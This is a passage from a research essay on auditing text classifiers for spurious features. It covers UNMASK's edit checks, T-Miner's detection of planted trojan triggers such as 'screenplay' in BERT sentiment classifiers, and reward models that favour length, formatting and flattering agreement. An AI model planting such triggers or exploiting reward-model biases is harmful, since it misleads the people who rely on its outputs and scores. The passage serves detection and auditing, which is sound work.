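| enjoyable | +0.35 | −0.20 (−0.25 to −0.15) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) |

For "Spielberg", the changes after deletion have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15 / √100 = 0.015, so the interval extends 0.03 to either side of the mean.

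Based on the unguided texts alone, "Spielberg" and "family" look equally suspicious. Deleting "family" has almost no effect, so the classifier must be responding to other words in those reviews. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers the score, and so does rewriting the passage without the name. Deleting "enjoyable" removes some of a review's praise, but if the auditor changes "an enjoyable film" to "a film I was glad to see", the praise and the score both stay the same, as we would expect for a word that is relevant to the task.

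The replacement word may also influence the classifier. Changing "my family" to "my friends" tests the difference between the two words, and "friends" is on the same Therapy list. Using several replacements reduces this risk. If the language model rarely writes a word such as "Spielberg", the auditor can also insert it into reviews that don't mention him.

If the change has a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a mean change of 0.03. That takes 400 queries, compared with 4,900 for tree search on a single review. At the price assumed earlier, a hundredth of a cent per query, the 400 queries cost four cents.

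A language model can do the editing, but most research on edited texts has had a different goal. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five ways of changing a text slightly so that a BERT classifier changes its label. The language models' edits read naturally but often failed to change the label, while older methods that use the classifier's gradients to choose replacement words were effective. This failure would be a problem for someone searching for unknown features. It matters much less to an auditor who removes a known word to see whether the label changes, because an unchanged label is also informative.

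### A correlation in the data may not be used by the model

*UNMASK* automates both the search for suspicious patterns and the check that the classifier uses them. The main test is on natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The procedure starts from 5,000 training examples.

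1. GPT-4o reads the examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns as lines of code. It proposed 625 for this dataset, and 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a label and requires the association to appear again in the 30% of examples held back for this purpose. The ten best patterns go on to the next step.
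3. The classifier must show signs of being misled. Among examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, it must predict the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then works out the label without knowing what it should be, and sends failed attempts back with comments.
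5. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

The filter measures association with the odds ratio. In these data, 32% of contradictions had a negation word in the hypothesis, and the other published figures imply that about 14% of the remaining examples also had one. The odds of a negation word are therefore 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47 for contradictions and 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.16 for the rest, which gives a ratio of about 2.9.

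The introduction gives 2.86 as the odds ratio of the word "never" and notes that this doesn't show whether a BERT model trained on the data relies on the word. In the results, 2.86 is the odds ratio for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". The edits provided evidence that BERT does rely on these words, since removing them lowered its probability of a contradiction by 7.9 points on average. The table gives the results for all ten patterns. RoBERTa is a similar model with more thorough pretraining.

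| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Change on BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half the words in common | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
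| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
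| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The check therefore confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. BERT used three patterns that had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, including one with an odds ratio of 8.05. Both models learned from the same data, so every pattern had the same odds ratio for both, and no statistic computed from the data alone could have revealed this difference.

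The test did not confirm that either model uses the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01. The researchers take this as a sign that neither model uses it, but the evidence for that is weak. The mean change on BERT, −7.4 points, is about as large as for the negation words. The test had only 27 edited examples, and detecting an effect of this size with 80% probability at the 1% threshold would take roughly 120. Every example that matches this pattern also contains a negation word in the hypothesis, and BERT does respond to negation words.

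The confirmed effects are also less certain than they look. A person checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and found that the correct label was unchanged in 45. The other five were subtle cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If such changes caused a drop of 50 points, they alone would lower the average by 5 points, which could account for most of the smallest effects in the table but not for the drop of 15 points. The word-overlap patterns have independent support, because retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy from 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading.

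The edits usually removed several patterns at once, so each change is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes. This matters especially for the second task, recognising toxic online comments, where all ten patterns passed, with drops of 24 to 67 points in one BERT training run. When the edits removed only one pattern at a time, interjections no longer passed for BERT. An auditor who wants to claim that a classifier has a particular bias should therefore remove one feature at a time.

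For sentiment, the check confirmed none of the words the filter had selected, such as "terrible" and "superb". The average changes were only 0.3 points on one set of film reviews and 0.7 on another. The classifiers may still use these words, because the edits had to keep a negative review negative without "terrible" and so had to express the criticism in another way. The stable score shows that the classifier responds to the substitute as well, just as it did to "enjoyable" in the invented example. Simply deleting "terrible" would show whether the classifier uses it at all.

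Words that are relevant to the task can still fail this test. One of the patterns for toxic comments was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". The edits were supposed to keep the comments toxic, and a human check found that they did in 49 of 50 cases. But removing the insults lowered BERT's score by 67 points. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, but a classifier that misses hostility when there is no insult relies on insults too much.

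Unlike Therapy, *UNMASK* needs training texts. The streaming service's auditor could instead give *UNMASK* generated reviews labeled by the classifier. The third step also needs correct labels, which people or a language model would have to supply.

In the toxic comments, ranking single words by their association with the toxic label produced ten insults and no mention of any demographic group. The patterns that GPT-4o proposed covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had marked, including black, Muslim and Christian people. Therapy's list of 20 words could easily fill up with obvious features, as the single-word ranking did, and leave no room for the biases that an auditor cares about.

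*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2026) also proposes explanations and tests them, but for image classifiers. It first generates many images that differ slightly from an original but receive another label. One model describes the differences in words, and a language model condenses the descriptions into a few hypotheses about the classifier's general rules. *GIFT* then alters images according to each hypothesis and measures the effect on the classifier. The method found unexpected biases in classifiers of faces and driving scenes. An auditor of a text classifier could similarly test explanations stated as whole sentences, such as "reviews that mention watching with others score higher", and not only single words.

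### A generator trained to find planted triggers

Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, trained a text generator against a suspect classifier two years before Therapy. They were looking for trojans, the planted rules that Casper and colleagues later used to test explanations of image classifiers. In text, a word or short phrase triggers the rule. In one example, an attacker inserted "screenplay" into some negative film reviews in the training data and labeled them positive. The resulting classifier rated a scathing review negative with 91% confidence, but positive with 95% confidence once the review contained "screenplay".

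Their method works without any real texts.

1. Draw random words from the classifier's vocabulary and string them together, 15 at a time.
2. Train a generator to rewrite these strings. The training rewards it for keeping most of each string, for changing the classifier's label, and for making similar changes to every string. The last of these favours triggers, because a trigger works in almost any text.
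3. Collect the words that the generator has added and insert them into 200 other strings. Keep the additions that change the label at least 60% of the time.
4. Compare the classifier's internal response to these additions with its response to random phrases. If any addition stands out, report a trojan.

In the main test, the method detected all 240 classifiers with a trojan and wrongly flagged three of 240 clean ones, an accuracy of 99.4%. The paper instead reports 98.75% accuracy for 1,100 models, a total that includes further tests, but 98.75% is the share of clean models that passed in the main test. Without the reward for similar changes, the method missed 16 of 50 trojans.

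All three false alarms came from classifiers of restaurant reviews, where the generator had found phrases like "delicious gem phenomenal". "Delicious" occurred in 20% of the positive training reviews, so inserting it had much the same effect as inserting a trigger. The classifier does use the word, but the word is relevant to the task, so it isn't a spurious feature.

The method recovered at least one word of every trigger in the main test, but never all the words of a four-word phrase. When the triggers consisted of very common words, it missed 25 of 150 trojans, and in 63 of the 125 it reported, it flagged words other than the trigger. It also raised false alarms for 16 of 40 clean spam classifiers whose labels were easy to change with random edits. Its main limitation is that it needs the classifier's gradients and internal states, which the streaming service's auditor can't see.

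Random strings worked here even though a classifier's score for nonsense is usually a poor guide to how it treats real texts. A strong trigger overrides the text around it, and Azizi and colleagues found that additions which changed the labels of nonsense usually changed those of real texts too. A weak preference for a director's name may not carry over to real texts as reliably.

Part of the idea would work without access to the classifier's internals. The auditor could insert each word of a 10,000-word vocabulary into the same 200 unguided reviews and rank the words by the mean change in score. This would take two million queries, about a fifteenth of what Therapy needs for two classes. It would also test "Spielberg" even if the language model never wrote the name. "Great" and "masterpiece" would still be near the top of the list, and phrases would be missing, but the scan would measure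 the effect of each word directly. Nobody appears to have compared such a scan with cooperative generation, and the comparison seems worth making.

### Length and format in reward models

Spurious features don't have to be words. The most familiar examples come from reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to write better ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which two answers with rewards r₁ and r₂ determine the probability that people prefer the first:

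p(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose bolding key phrases raises an answer's reward from 1.0 to 1.5 without changing its content. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the bold version 62% of the time.

Training against a reward model resembles cooperative generation because both push the text toward whatever scores well, so any spurious feature the reward model has learned should become more common in the answers. Length is the best-documented example. Reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful. *SteerRM* (2026) also lists politeness and formatting, and cites a benchmark on which many reward models barely beat chance when style didn't help identify the right answer.

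*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a case in which a scoring checklist favored longer answers. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Criteria that reward leaving something out had no such link with length. The generated answers grew longer during training, which exposed a flaw in the scoring rule that someone reading the criteria one by one could have missed.

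The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias can push a model toward another. After a correction for length, the most likely substitutes are flattering agreement with the user and a confident tone. So if the streaming service retrains its classifier to ignore directors' names, an auditor needs to generate new texts and search again, because the classifier may now rely on a weaker shortcut instead.

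These examples are weaker evidence than the discovery of an unknown feature would be, because length is easy to notice and researchers were already looking for it. *UNMASK* searched for unknown patterns in a collection of preferred and rejected answers, but did not test any reward model. Some of its findings are also hard to interpret. Refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the preferred answer, but one would expect a good answer to do that. In another part of the data, answers of more than 300 words were more common among the rejected ones, the opposite of the usual bias.

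Therapy's word list would miss a classifier's preference for long texts, because the default tf-idf calculation evens out most differences in length. The published samples also tend to break off mid-sentence, so the generator seems to have had a fixed length limit, which would hide the preference in the texts too. An auditor should let the texts end naturally and compare guided with unguided ones on length, punctuation, capital letters and line breaks. The edit check also works for these features. To test length, for example, the auditor could shorten a review without changing its opinion.

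### A test with planted features

Researchers could test whether cooperative generation can reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspects by planting features in neural classifiers and seeing which methods find them. The glass-box test suggested earlier would help an auditor choose settings, but this one would compare methods, so it needs many classifiers and strong competing methods.

Each classifier's cue is one ordinary word, such as a director's surname or "Tuesday", inserted where it reads naturally. The cue occurs in 2% of the training reviews, and 90% of those are positive. A twin classifier learns from the same reviews with the cue spread evenly over both classes. If a method also lists the word for the twin, it has detected a tendency of the language model. A few more classifiers could have a cue that isn't a word, such as the review's length or a question at the end.

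How often a cue appears in the language model's texts affects whether a method can find it. The test should vary this frequency while keeping the cue's frequency in the training data constant, because the training frequency affects whether the classifier learns the cue.

| Texts by the language model that contain the cue | Expected number in 6,000 unguided texts | Number of cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 8 |
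| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.3 | 8 |

Before running any method, the researchers insert each cue into 200 held-out reviews. They replace any cue that doesn't raise the classifier's score by at least 0.10 on average, because the classifier hasn't learned that cue well enough.

Chaffin and Delaunay's unguided baseline is a natural choice, but a fair comparison should also give it the same token budget as Therapy. Generating 6,000 reviews of 98 tokens by tree search with full roll-outs can take about 1.4 billion tokens, enough to write more than 14 million unguided reviews with the language model. A cue that occurs in one text out of 20,000 would then appear more than 700 times, and the classifier would need only half as many queries as with tree search. Therapy should also be compared with re-ranking, SHAP on unguided texts, SHAP on public reviews, and the scan that inserts every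 word of a vocabulary.

A method counts as finding a cue if the cue word is among its top 50 for the positive class, is not among the top 50 for the twin, and passes the edit check on fresh texts. Therapy would be worth using if it found at least half of the cues at the middle level and clearly more than the unguided baseline did with the same budget. With 24 cues, the test could distinguish an 80% success rate from a 40% one, but only with all levels pooled. Comparing methods at each level would take about three times as many cues.

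This experiment is large but possible. Running Therapy on 24 classifiers and their twins requires about 1.4 billion queries, which take eight days if the classifier scores 2,000 texts per second. Azizi and colleagues trained hundreds of classifiers for their tests.

In the final stage, people who don't know the cues should read each list of 50 words and choose five to test, as an auditor with limited time would. If "Tuesday" is 40th and nobody chooses it, the audit has missed the cue even though the method listed it.
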